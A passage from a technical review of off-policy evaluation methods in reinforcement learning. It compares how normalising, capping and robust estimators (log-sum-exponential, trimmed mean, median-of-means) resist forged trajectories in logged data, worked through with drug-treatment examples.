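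Normalising does make some attacks more expensive. To lift the estimate from $V$ to a target $t$, the attacker needs $x=t-V$ against IS and $x=(t-V)/(1-t)$ against WIS. If the doctors' policy is worth 0.7, WIS takes about 3.3 times as much forged weight. The safety test also subtracts a margin, which is much wider for IS and works in the other direction. With 1,500 clean trajectories, a clean estimate of 0.5 and $\delta=0.05$, a bad policy passes after this many forgeries:

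| Largest weight $w_{\max}$ | IS | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (two visits) | 90 | 143 |
| 27 (three visits) | 62 | 48 |

The normalised and unnormalised estimates are about level at $w_{\max}=20$. Below that, normalising gives real protection on an ordinary log. The protection fails when episodes are long, because one forged trajectory can then outweigh the rest of the log, as it did in both of Ozisik and Thomas's experiments.

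WIS is most vulnerable to forgeries when the clean weights are tiny, and a floor under the divisor can reduce the damage. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses a version that divides by the sum of the weights or by $\tau n$, whichever is larger, where $\tau$ is a constant below the expected average weight. The analysis concerns sampling distributions that the user has to estimate, but the floor would also help against small forgeries. Suppose there are 1,500 clean trajectories, each with a weight of 0.01 and a return of 0. One forgery with a weight of 100 and a return of 1 raises ordinary WIS to 0.87. With $\tau=0.5$, the divisor is 750 and the estimate is 0.13. A forged weight of 3.5 billion would still raise the estimate to 1. The floor also means that the estimate is no longer invariant to the scale of the weights, so $\tau$ has to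 suit their size.

### Confidence bounds for normalised estimates

The strict bound for WIS by Kuzborskij and colleagues rests on the Efron–Stein inequality, which needs independent cases but not independent terms. The squared movements of the estimate, as a fresh draw replaces each case in turn, add up to a limit on the variance. In WIS, replacing a case can move the estimate by at most the old case's share of the total weight plus the new one's. For their single-decision problems, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

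$$J(\pi_e)\;\ge\; B\,(\text{WIS}-\epsilon)\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where negative values count as 0. The term $\epsilon$ comes from the Efron–Stein step, and the last term covers chance in which patients or users appear in the log. The factor $B$ handles the bias of WIS. It is almost 1 when the two policies coincide and shrinks as they diverge. Because $B$ multiplies the estimate, a low estimate loses less than a high one, and Kuzborskij and colleagues credit this treatment of bias with making the bound much tighter than an earlier version. The user can calculate $\epsilon$ and $B$ by simulating actions from $\pi_b$, without a model of the rewards.

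In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the bound stayed below the true value in all 100 runs. The policies differed so much that the log was only about as informative as 655 cases collected under the new policy. Kuzborskij and colleagues used the bound to choose among three policies in a simulated problem and chose the best one every time. A simpler bound for the same estimator, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was too loose to select any policy.

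The strict guarantee requires a large margin on smaller logs. With 1,500 cases and $\delta=0.05$, the formula subtracts about 0.24 even if the two policies are identical, while the Hoeffding margin that Ozisik and Thomas use for WIS is 0.03.

The bound also depends on clean data. Its proof assumes that $\pi_b$ chose every logged action and that the cases are independent, and an attacker who has read the log violates both assumptions. A single dominant forgery sends the bound to 0, but an attacker can split the same forged weight among 100 trajectories. If each is small next to the clean total, their combined contribution to the variance is about 100 times smaller than that of the single forgery, while WIS rises by the same amount.

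### A better estimator for clean data

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that normalising is not the best way to reduce variance in the first place. Their alternative subtracts a baseline $\beta$ from every return and adds it back at the end:

$$\beta+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(g_i-\beta)$$

Since the weights have expectation 1, this estimator is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$. Jeunen and Gupta prove that on large logs with bounded weights, WIS behaves like this estimator with $\beta=J(\pi_e)$. The baseline with the lowest variance is the covariance of $w$ and $wg$ divided by the variance of $w$, which usually differs from $J(\pi_e)$. In the drug example, this baseline is 0.395, while $J(\pi_e)$ is 0.5. The variance per patient is 0.70 for IS, about 0.055 for WIS on a large log and 0.006 with the best baseline.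 Jeunen and Gupta still consider WIS a convenient default for very small logs.

Their proof assumes clean data, and on a corrupted log the ranking can reverse. With a fixed baseline, the forgeries raise the estimate by about $(1-\beta)x$, which has no upper bound. In the drug example with $x=10$, they raise it by 6, compared with 0.45 for WIS. Estimating the baseline from the corrupted log doesn't bound the estimate either. An attacker could add two forgeries to a log of 1,500 ordinary patients, one with a weight of 500,000 and a return of 1, and the other with a weight of 1,000,000 and a return of 0. The estimate would then be about 133, while WIS would be about 0.33.

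## The case for capping the weights

Capping limits the size of each importance weight, whereas normalising only divides it by the total. The analyst picks a number $c$, the cap, and reduces every larger weight to $c$. A forged patient with a weight of 3.5 billion then counts for no more than $c$. Ozisik and Thomas built their defence, Panacea, on this idea.

### Capping as a way to reduce variance

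Capping was in use before the security problem arose. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, replaced each weight $w$ with $\min(w,\tau)$ because very large weights come from regions where the log has too few samples to be informative. If no return exceeds 1, the variance of the capped average over $n$ trajectories is at most $\tau/n$. The cap introduces a bias, which shrinks if $\tau$ grows with the log. Ionides recommended $\tau=\sqrt n$ as a general choice, which is about 39 for 1,500 trajectories.

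Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used a similar rule to get better confidence intervals. They used 22 million logged search pages to estimate how changes to an advertising system would affect clicks and revenue. Ozisik and Thomas credit them with introducing capping to reinforcement learning, but the 2013 paper's rule sets weights above the limit to zero instead of reducing them to the limit.

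Analysts still use caps mainly to control variance. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, derive a formula for the threshold that minimises mean squared error, and use a model of the rewards wherever the weight exceeds that threshold. In the benchmark *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a cap of 50 lowered the median error from 0.111 to 0.090 when some weights exceeded 50. According to the benchmark, a cap can't make up for a log that rarely contains the new policy's actions.

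A cap that suits clean data can be far too high for corrupted data. If 1% of the $n$ trajectories in a log are forged, they can raise the IS estimate by up to $0.01\sqrt n$ under a cap of $\sqrt n$. This limit is 0.39 for 1,500 trajectories and about 12 for 1.5 million, so the estimate becomes less secure as the log grows.

### How Panacea sets the cap

Panacea works backwards from the amount of corruption that the user is willing to tolerate.

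1. Choose the tolerance α, the failure probability $\delta$ and an upper bound $k$ on the number of forgeries. The rest of the log counts as the $n$ clean trajectories.
2. Compute the cap $c$ from α, $k$, $\delta$ and $n$. The formula depends on the estimator.
3. Compute the weight of every trajectory and reduce any weight above $c$ to $c$. This applies to the whole log, since the user doesn't know which trajectories are forged.
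4. Compute the estimate and its lower confidence bound from the capped weights, and run the safety test. To use the security guarantee, require the bound to reach $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$.

For IS, every capped term $\min(w,c)\,g$ lies between 0 and $c$. The cap therefore replaces $w_{\max}$ both in the sampling margin and in the worst forgery. Write $A=s_n-s_{n+k}$ for the amount by which the forgeries shrink the sampling margin. The worst-case rise in the bound is then $c\,\big(A+k/(n+k)\big)$, and setting it equal to α gives

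$$c_{\text{IS}}=\frac{\alpha}{s_n-s_{n+k}+\dfrac{k}{n+k}}$$

Since $A$ is usually tiny, the cap is close to $\alpha/\varepsilon$, the tolerance divided by the corrupted fraction. With 1,500 clean trajectories, 15 forgeries, $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the cap is 9.9. Each forgery can then add at most 0.0066 to the average, and all 15 together can add 0.098. The narrower margin accounts for the remaining 0.002 of the tolerance.

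The cap also tightens the bound. If $w_{\max}$ is 100, the margin the test subtracts falls from 3.14 to 0.31. If the formula gives a cap above $w_{\max}$, as it would for the drug example with two visits, the weights stay the same and the log already meets the chosen tolerance.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper doubted that users could always find a realistic upper bound on $k$. For IS, underestimating $k$ weakens the protection gradually. If the log in this example contained 30 forgeries instead of 15, the bound could rise by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

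For WIS, the same substitution in the worst-case formula gives $\alpha=A+kc/(w_{\min}+kc)$, and solving for $c$ gives

$$c_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{w_{\min}\,(\alpha-A)}{k\,(1-\alpha+A)}$$

### An attacker who knows the cap

Ozisik and Thomas prove that the best attack stays the same even if the attacker knows that the analyst is using Panacea. The bound still rises with a forged trajectory's weight and return, and capping limits the weight to $c$. The original attack, with weight $w_{\max}$ and return 1, already reaches both the cap and the maximum return. The attacker can't change the cap either, because it depends on the chosen settings and the two policies, not on the contents of the trajectories.

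An attacker who knows the cap can hide forgeries more easily, because a weight of exactly $c$ does as much damage as a weight of 3.5 billion and looks far more ordinary. This leaves α unchanged, since the guarantee doesn't rely on spotting forgeries.

The rule that Bottou and colleagues used would instead give zero weight to any forgery above the limit. An attacker who didn't know the limit might waste every forgery, while one who did would aim just below it. In practice, Bottou and colleagues set the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the log, although they note that the theory requires choosing it before seeing the data. This shortcut is dangerous against an attacker, because five forgeries with enormous weights would raise the limit, and any further forgeries with slightly smaller weights would then count in full.

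### Why capped IS keeps its guarantee

A cap biases the estimate, which might seem to invalidate the confidence bound. For IS it doesn't, because returns are never negative and a smaller weight can only lower a term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\min(w,c)\,g]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w\,g]=J(\pi_e)$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the left-hand side, which is therefore also a lower bound on $J(\pi_e)$. On clean data, a policy worse than the doctors' still passes with probability at most $\delta$, as α-security requires.

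*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used the same argument to get tighter bounds on clean data. Its test used 100,000 trajectories from a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Without a cap, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million. The paper's method, which combines a cap of about 100 with an inequality that uses the observed variance, gave a bound of 0.154.

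The theorem in "High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation" requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data used for the bound, so the paper uses one twentieth of the log to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound. Panacea's cap for IS meets this requirement as long as the user doesn't adjust α or $k$ after looking at the result.

The argument also requires every return to be at least 0. Suppose a hospital records outcomes as losses by subtracting 1 from every return in the drug example. The doctors' policy is then worth −0.3 and the harmful new policy −0.5. With weights capped at 3, the new policy's expected estimate is −0.275, so it looks better than the doctors' policy. The cap has removed most of the weight from the patients who got two doses and did worst. Rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1 before capping prevents this.

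However, capping also makes good policies harder to approve. On the original scale, a cap of 3 lowers the expected IS estimate for the new drug policy from 0.5 to 0.35. Because true weights average 1 and no return exceeds 1, this loss is at most 1 minus the average capped weight. Here that limit is 0.375, and the actual loss is 0.15. Bottou and colleagues used the same kind of limit to decide whether they needed more data or a log collected with wider exploration.

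Capping the product $wg$, as Thomas and colleagues did, avoids part of the loss that comes from capping the weight alone, as Panacea does. For returns between 0 and 1, $\min(wg,c)$ is never smaller than $\min(w,c)\,g$. Both lie between 0 and $c$, and neither has an expected value above $J(\pi_e)$, so the confidence bound and the worst-case rise stay the same. In the drug example with a cap of 3, capping the product raises the expected estimate from 0.35 to 0.46. A version of Panacea for IS that capped products would therefore approve more good policies with the same security. Ionides preferred to cap the weights, but mainly because in some problems extreme outcomes contribute a large part of the average. Returns between 0 and 1 can't do this to the same degree.

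### How the cap for WIS removes the new policy from the estimate

The argument for IS doesn't carry over to WIS, because a cap shrinks the divisor too. In the earlier table of five patients, reducing patient 5's weight from 9 to 3 raises WIS from 0.432 to 0.477. In this small log, the change happens to bring the estimate closer to the new policy's value of 0.5. On a large log, lowering the cap moves WIS away from 0.5:

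| Cap $c$ | IS on a large log | WIS on a large log |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (no effect) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1/9 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

As the cap falls, IS approaches 0 while WIS approaches 0.7, the value of the doctors' policy. When the cap reaches 1/9, the smallest weight in the example, all the weights are equal.

Panacea's formula for WIS nearly always gives a cap below that point. Ozisik and Thomas do not mention this consequence, but it follows from their formula in a few lines. Dividing both sides by $w_{\min}$ gives

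$$\frac{c_{\text{WIS}}}{w_{\min}}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\alpha-A}{1-(\alpha-A)}$$

If α is at most one half, then $\alpha-A$ is below one half and the second fraction is below 1. With at least one forgery, $c$ is therefore smaller than $w_{\min}$. Every weight in the log is at least $w_{\min}$, so the cap reduces all of them to the same number. That number cancels:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{\sum_i c\,g_i}{\sum_i c}=\text{the plain average of the logged returns}$$

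This average measures the behaviour policy, and the evaluation policy affects it only by giving a weight of 0 to trajectories with actions it never takes. With 1,500 clean trajectories, 15 forgeries and α = 0.1, the formula gives a cap of 0.0008 for the drug example. For the five patients, WIS becomes 0.68, as it would for a policy that gave the drug at only 1% of visits. Larger values of $k$ make the problem worse. With 15 forgeries, all the weights become equal for any α up to about 0.94.

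On clean data, the lower bound from a test based on this average reaches $J(\pi_b)$ with probability at most $\delta$, whether the policy being evaluated is excellent or harmful. The test is safe only because it rarely approves any policy, so a hospital would get the same protection by never changing its treatment.

The cap formula can fail to keep the worst-case rise within the chosen tolerance α. Its derivation assumes that the clean weights still add up to at least $w_{\min}$ after capping, but a cap below $w_{\min}$ shrinks them too. Once all the weights are equal, forgeries make up $k/(n+k)$ of the total, and lowering the cap further doesn't reduce that share. With 15 forgeries and 1,500 clean trajectories, the worst-case rise can't fall below 0.01006, so the cap that the formula gives for α = 0.01 slightly misses that tolerance.

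A weaker form of this problem affects caps that analysts choose to control variance. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that a cap is hard to tune and can lead a learning algorithm to reproduce the logging policy with little improvement.

### A cap based on the total weight

The formula for WIS fails because it compares the forgeries with a single tiny weight. Comparing them with the total weight of the log works better. Let $T(c)$ be the sum of all the capped weights, including the forged ones. Any $k$ trajectories have a combined weight of at most $kc$, so their share of the total is at most $kc/T(c)$. Adding them can't raise WIS by more than that share. The user therefore needs

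$$k\,c\;\le\;\alpha\,T(c)$$

For an exact guarantee, $\alpha-A$ should replace α to cover the narrower sampling margin, but here the difference is only 0.0002. In the worst case, every forgery has weight $c$. If $\bar w_c$ is the average capped weight of the clean trajectories, then $T(c)=n\bar w_c+kc$ and the condition becomes

$$c\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\,n}{k\,(1-\alpha)}\;\bar w_c$$

With $n=1{,}500$, $k=15$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the factor is 150/13.5, so the cap can be about 11 times the average capped clean weight instead of a small fraction of the smallest weight. Since $\bar w_c$ also depends on $c$, the user has to search for the cap, starting at $w_{\max}$ and lowering it until the condition holds. A solution exists for any $\alpha$ larger than the forgeries' share of the log and $A$ combined.

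The user can check the condition without knowing which trajectories are forged, but if the cap is chosen from the test data, the attacker has some influence over it. It is safer for the user to follow Thomas and colleagues and choose the cap on a separate part of the log, which the attacker must be unable to tamper with. The user then checks the condition on the remaining trajectories and rejects the new policy if the condition fails. If it holds, the corrupted bound exceeds the clean bound computed with the same cap by at most α.

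This cap keeps more information about the new policy than Panacea's, though less as episodes get longer. Suppose the return in the drug example falls steadily from 0.8 for a patient with no doses to 0.4 for one with a dose at every visit. The doctors' policy is then worth 0.7 and the new policy 0.5, however many visits there are. With the same $n$, $k$ and α, the cap and the value to which WIS converges on clean data are:

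| Visits | Largest weight | Cap | Capped WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | none needed | 0.50 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.019 | 0.63 |

With twenty visits, 15 forgeries can raise the capped WIS estimate from 0.63 to at most 0.67, whereas a single forgery would raise the uncapped estimate almost to 1. But capping also pulls the estimate towards the value of the doctors' policy, so it understates improvements. Suppose the drug helps instead, so that the return rises from 0.6 with no doses to 1 with a dose at every visit. The new policy is then worth 0.9, and the doctors' policy is still worth 0.7. With ten visits, capped WIS converges to 0.80, so the new policy usually misses the required 0.8 once the margin of 0.03 is subtracted.

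Capped WIS can also make a harmful policy look good without any forgeries. In another two-visit example, patients have a return of 0.5 without the drug, 1 after one dose and 0 after two. The doctors' policy has an expected return of 0.66 and the new policy only 0.41, because more than half of the new policy's patients get both doses. If the user allows for 80 forgeries alongside 1,500 clean trajectories, with α = 0.1, the cap is about 1. On clean data, WIS then converges to about 0.81, and the new policy usually passes even with the threshold raised to 0.76. Quasi-α-security doesn't rule this out, because it limits only how many more false passes corruption can cause. With the same cap, IS gives about 0.41 and the policy fails.

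## The case for replacing the average

Normalising and capping change the weights but still take an average. On a third view, the problem is the average itself, because a single term can move it without limit. Supporters of this view instead use summaries that limit the influence of large values or exclude the most extreme ones.

### The log-sum-exponential estimator

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose an estimator for problems with a single decision per case. Applied to trajectories, it is

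$$\text{LSE}_\lambda=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda w_i g_i}\right),\qquad \lambda<0$$

The formula turns each weighted return $wg$ into a number between 0 and 1, averages those numbers and converts the result back to the original scale. With $\lambda=-0.1$, a weighted return of 0 becomes 1, a return of 0.6 becomes 0.94, and a return of 100 becomes 0.00005. Larger values make almost no further difference, so a weight of 3.5 billion affects the estimate hardly more than a weight of 100. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the estimate approaches the IS estimate. For any negative $\lambda$ it never exceeds the IS estimate, because the exponential function is convex.

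Behnamnia and colleagues illustrate the benefit with samples from a Pareto distribution that has a true mean of 1 and occasionally produces huge values. With $\lambda=-0.1$ and 1,000 samples, they report a mean squared error of 0.060, against 1.020 for the plain mean. The tradeoff is a bias of 0.16, which is always downward.

The size of this gain is uncertain. The distribution has infinite variance, so the error measured for the plain mean depends heavily on the largest values in the sample. The published variances also fall too slowly as the sample grows, and they match running averages across the sample sizes. A direct calculation for 1,000 samples gives the log-sum-exponential estimator a variance of about 0.001 instead of the reported 0.034. At that variance, nearly all of its error is bias, which more data can't reduce unless $\lambda$ moves closer to 0.

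### How far forgeries can move it

The worst case for this estimator takes only a few lines to derive. Let $E$ be the average of $e^{\lambda wg}$ over the $n$ clean trajectories. An attacker adds $k$ trajectories with arbitrarily large weighted returns. Each contributes almost 0 to the sum, but the divisor grows from $n$ to $n+k$, so the average becomes $nE/(n+k)$. The estimate therefore rises by

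$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{nE}{n+k}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E=\frac{1}{|\lambda|}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

No attack can exceed this limit, because $e^{\lambda wg}$ can't fall below 0. With 1,500 clean trajectories, 15 forgeries and $\lambda=-0.1$, the limit is about 0.10, however large the forged weights are. Capped IS has nearly the same limit with a cap of 10, so $1/|\lambda|$ acts like a cap.

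The estimator also fits into a safety test. Since $e^{\lambda wg}$ lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average, and the convexity argument turns the result into a valid lower bound on $J(\pi_e)$:

$$L_{\text{LSE}}=-\frac{1}{|\lambda|}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda w_i g_i}+s_n\right)$$

Forgeries shrink the average by at most a factor of $n/(n+k)$ and the sampling margin by less than that, so this bound also rises by at most $\ln(1+k/n)/|\lambda|$. A user who can tolerate a rise of α can set $|\lambda|=\ln(1+k/n)/\alpha$. The bound doesn't involve $w_{\max}$. For an estimate of 0.5 from 1,500 trajectories, with $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=-0.1$, the bound is 0.17, which is 0.33 below the estimate. Panacea subtracts a similar margin, 0.31, with its cap of 9.9.

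For clean data with finite variance, Behnamnia and colleagues suggest $\lambda=-1/\sqrt n$. This corresponds to the cap of $\sqrt n$ that Ionides recommended, and both choices make the estimate less secure as the logged dataset grows.

### The guarantee and experiments for noisy rewards

Behnamnia and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different kind of corruption, in which the logged actions are genuine but the rewards come from a distorted distribution. It limits the regret, meaning how much worse the policy with the highest estimate is than the best available policy. On a large log, the limit is approximately

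$$\frac{|\lambda|^{r}}{1+r}\,\nu\;+\;\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{\lambda^{2}}\,D$$

Here $\nu$ is an upper bound on the mean of $(wg)^{1+r}$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1. TV is the total variation distance between the true and distorted reward distributions, which measures how much probability the distortion has moved. The factor $D$ is roughly proportional to $|\lambda|$ when $\lambda$ is small. Moving $\lambda$ away from 0 therefore reduces the second term, due to noise, but increases the first, due to bias.

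The same analysis covers $m$ outliers added to $n$ ordinary samples. With $r=1$ and $\lambda=-1/\sqrt n$, the outliers add an error of order $m\sqrt n/(n+m)$. As the log grows, this error shrinks to zero if $m$ stays fixed, but it increases if $m$ is a fixed percentage of the log, as in the worst case above.

In their main noise experiment, Behnamnia and colleagues turned images of handwritten characters into a decision problem, with a reward of 1 for the correct label. They then changed some of the 1s to 0s at random and trained policies on the result. When a tenth of the 1s were changed, the log-sum-exponential estimator performed best. When half were changed, the policy trained with it labelled 88.7% of images correctly, compared with 88.8% for the power mean, another smoothed estimator, and 57.0% for BanditNet, which uses normalised weights. These results are only weak evidence about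 forgeries, because changing a 1 to a 0 never creates a large value.

In a second set of experiments, closer to the problem of corrupted trajectories, Behnamnia and colleagues added positive random noise to the rewards and measured the error of estimates from 1,000 samples. As the noise grew, the errors of WIS, truncated IS and the power mean became orders of magnitude larger than that of the log-sum-exponential estimator. The log-sum-exponential estimator limits the product of the weight and the reward, while truncation and the power mean limit only the weight. This advantage mostly disappears when returns lie between 0 and 1. Because the noise was random, the experiments don't show what an attacker who has read the log could do.

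### Other smoothed corrections

Several other estimators keep the average but replace a cap's sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. Smoothness matters mainly for training, since many learning algorithms need a gradient. Metelli, Russo and Restelli developed the power mean for this reason in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* and compared it with several alternatives.

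The table below shows the effect of five corrections on a trajectory with a return of 1. Implicit exploration uses the two action probabilities separately, so $\pi_e$ is fixed at 0.75 and $\pi_b$ is set to give the stated weight.

| Correction | Formula | $w=10$ | $w=1{,}000$ | $w=3.5$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | $w/(0.9+0.1w)$ | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Implicit exploration | $\pi_e/(\pi_b+0.1)$ | 4.3 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
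| Optimistic shrinkage | $400w/(w^2+400)$ | 8.0 | 0.4 | almost 0 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | $10\ln(1+0.1\,wg)$ | 6.9 | 46 | 197 |
| Fractional power | $\sqrt{w}$ | 3.2 | 32 | 59,049 |

Weights level off under the power mean and implicit exploration, so both methods protect against huge weights much as a cap does. Implicit exploration needs care with trajectories. In the drug example, no sequence of actions over twenty visits has a probability above 0.004 under the doctors' policy, so adding 0.1 to the denominator would make nearly every weight negligible.

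Under optimistic shrinkage, the corrected weight peaks at 10, when the original weight is 20, and then returns to 0. Forgeries with enormous weights have no effect, but an attacker who knows the formula would choose a weight of 20. Under logarithmic smoothing and fractional powers, the corrected weight keeps growing. One forged twenty-visit patient among 1,500 would raise the average by 0.13 under logarithmic smoothing and by 39 under the square root.

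Settings chosen for accuracy can undo the protection, as with $\lambda$ in the log-sum-exponential estimator. The setting Metelli and colleagues derive for the power mean lets the largest corrected weight grow with $\sqrt n$ and with the spread of the weights. For 1,500 patients with ten visits each, it allows corrected weights of up to about 1,100, and 15 forgeries could raise the estimate by more than 10.

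### Heavy tails and adversaries

Much of this work addresses heavy tails, where genuine data contain rare but very large values. Importance weights have heavy tails over long episodes. Guarantees for heavy-tailed data typically assume that the samples are independent and that some moment, such as the variance, is finite. Neither assumption holds for samples added by an attacker who has read the log.

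Robust statistics has separate guarantees for corrupted data. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025), for example, assumes an adversary who can replace data, which is a harsher model than Huber's. A guarantee against replacement also covers the added trajectories that Ozisik and Thomas study.

An estimator can have a guarantee for heavy tails without one for forged data, or the reverse. The plain median tolerates corruption of almost half the data, but it doesn't estimate the mean when the data are skewed. The theorems for the log-sum-exponential estimator cover heavy tails and random noise, while its protection against forgeries follows only from the calculation above. Trimmed means and median-of-means have proofs for both heavy tails and forged data.

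### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) analyse a version that pulls extreme values in instead of discarding them. To apply it to weighted returns, the user supplies δ and an upper limit on the corrupted fraction ε.

1. Split the log into two halves of $N$ trajectories each.
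2. Compute the trimming share $q=8\varepsilon+12\ln(4/\delta)/N$.
3. In one half, find the values that cut off the lowest and highest share $q$ of the weighted returns.
4. In the other half, move every weighted return outside these limits to the nearer limit, and take the average.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a clean weighted return. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the trimmed mean's error is at most of order $\sigma\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}\big)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, even if the adversary sees the data and knows the method. If the variance is known only to be finite, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. For distributions with light tails, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ improves to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) calls this resistance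 to adversaries an important advantage of the trimmed mean over other estimators that handle heavy tails equally well.

For weighted returns, the guarantee is usually too loose to use. With 1,500 clean trajectories, 15 forgeries and $\delta=0.05$, the trimming share is 15% at each end. In a ten-visit example from the section on capping, where the drug helps and the new policy is worth 0.9, $\sigma$ is about 68. Even without the constant, $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 6.8, while values range from 0 to 1.

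The safety test only has to prevent estimates that are too high, and a simpler trim is enough for that. Suppose the log contains $n$ clean trajectories and $k$ forgeries, and the user discards the $k$ largest weighted returns. The remaining $n$ values are the smallest in the log, so their average can't exceed the average of the $n$ clean ones, which is the clean IS estimate, whatever the attacker adds. With the usual margin for $n$ trajectories, the test is therefore safe without raising the threshold.

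That margin still depends on the largest possible weight, so the user also needs to cap the weights. With the same cap $c$, this test accepts every policy that Panacea's test for IS would accept, and sometimes others. Panacea's threshold allows for $k$ terms of size $c$, whether or not the log contains any, while trimming removes only what the $k$ largest terms contributed. Both tests keep the chance of accepting a worse policy at or below δ.

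### Median-of-means

Median-of-means splits the data at random into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. One forged trajectory can affect only the average of its own block. As long as fewer than half of the blocks contain forgeries, the median stays within the range of the clean blocks' averages.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove error rates against an adversary who inspects and replaces data. Their general theorem requires more than twice as many blocks as corrupted points, so 15 forgeries call for at least 31 blocks. To obtain the best rate, they also let the number of blocks depend on δ. For $\delta=0.05$ their formula gives at least 369 blocks, or about four trajectories per block in a log of 1,515.

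If the variance is finite, median-of-means has an error of order $\sigma\big(\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}+\sqrt\varepsilon\big)$, the same rate as the trimmed mean, where $n$ is now the number of trajectories in the whole log. The second term doesn't shrink as the log grows, and with 1% corruption and $\delta=0.05$ it exceeds the first after about 370 trajectories. For light tails, median-of-means is worse than the trimmed mean because its error falls only to order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. At 1% corruption, the rate is 0.046 for median-of-means and 0.021 for the trimmed mean, before constants.

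Using the minimum number of blocks gives little protection in practice. In the two-visit example where the drug does harm, the new policy is worth 0.5 and the doctors' policy 0.7. Suppose each of the 15 forgeries falls in a different block and makes that block's average huge. With the minimum of 31 blocks, each containing 48 patients, the median is then the highest of the 16 clean block averages, typically about 0.73. With 61 blocks of 24 patients, the median is about 0.56. But each smaller block is less likely to contain the rare patients who matter most.

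Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, apply the method to offline reinforcement learning. One version takes the median of importance-sampling estimates from separate parts of the log. They aim to handle heavy-tailed rewards, not an adversary. They build on a result for means that uses $8\ln(2/\delta)$ blocks, rounded up, which is 30 for $\delta=0.05$ regardless of how many trajectories might be forged. Fifteen forgeries could spoil half of those blocks, so the guarantee wouldn't hold against an adversary.

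### When the largest values are the evidence

The main objection to all of these methods is that the extreme values in importance sampling may be the most informative, because they come from the trajectories that the new policy favours most. Metelli and colleagues warn that general-purpose robust estimators may not account for such features of the problem.

In the ten-visit example, patients with seven or more doses make up 0.35% of the log but account for 80% of the new policy's value. The table below gives typical estimates from 1,515 patients, none of them forged, when the new policy is worth 0.9 and the doctors' policy 0.7.

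| Method | Two visits | Ten visits |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exponential, $\lambda=-0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Average without the 15 largest values | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Median of 31 block averages | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean of Lugosi and Mendelson | 0.39 | 0.02 |

With two visits, three of the methods still give the new policy an estimate above 0.7, before allowing for sampling error. With ten visits, all four make an excellent treatment look far worse than the old one.

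Defenders of these methods can reply that underestimating a new policy is the safer mistake, because a hospital that relies on a low estimate keeps its old treatment. Returns are never negative, so discarding or shrinking the largest terms lowers the estimate. This is guaranteed for the log-sum-exponential estimator and for the average without the $k$ largest values, but median-of-means only tends to lower the estimate, as its value of 0.73 for a harmful policy shows.

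They can also reply that some of this loss is unavoidable. Lugosi and Mendelson consider an adversary who lowers the highest values in a sample to a fixed level. The result looks like an uncorrupted sample from a distribution without those high values, so no estimator can determine which of the two means is correct. A similar argument applies to added trajectories. Suppose 1% of a log consists of patients with large importance weights and excellent outcomes. The new policy is good if these records are genuine but may be harmful if they are forged, and an estimator that uses only the weighted returns must give the same answer either way.

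This second reply is strongest when the large values are about as numerous as the forgeries the user expects. It doesn't justify trimming 15% of the values at each end to guard against 1% corruption. An analyst may also know more than the weighted returns. In the drug example, the two policies alone determine how often each weight should occur, so 15 extra patients with ten doses would stand out in a log that would normally contain none.

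Even an uncorrupted log may lack the data needed to estimate the new policy's value. Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound on any estimator's error by constructing a case in which the new policy's entire value depends on one outcome that the old policy rarely produces. If that outcome is missing from the log, the data don't show whether it is good or bad. In the ten-visit example, patients with eight or more doses account for 55% of the new policy's value, and a log of 1,500 patients has a 54% chance of containing none of them.

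## The case for trusted data or for methods without trajectory weights

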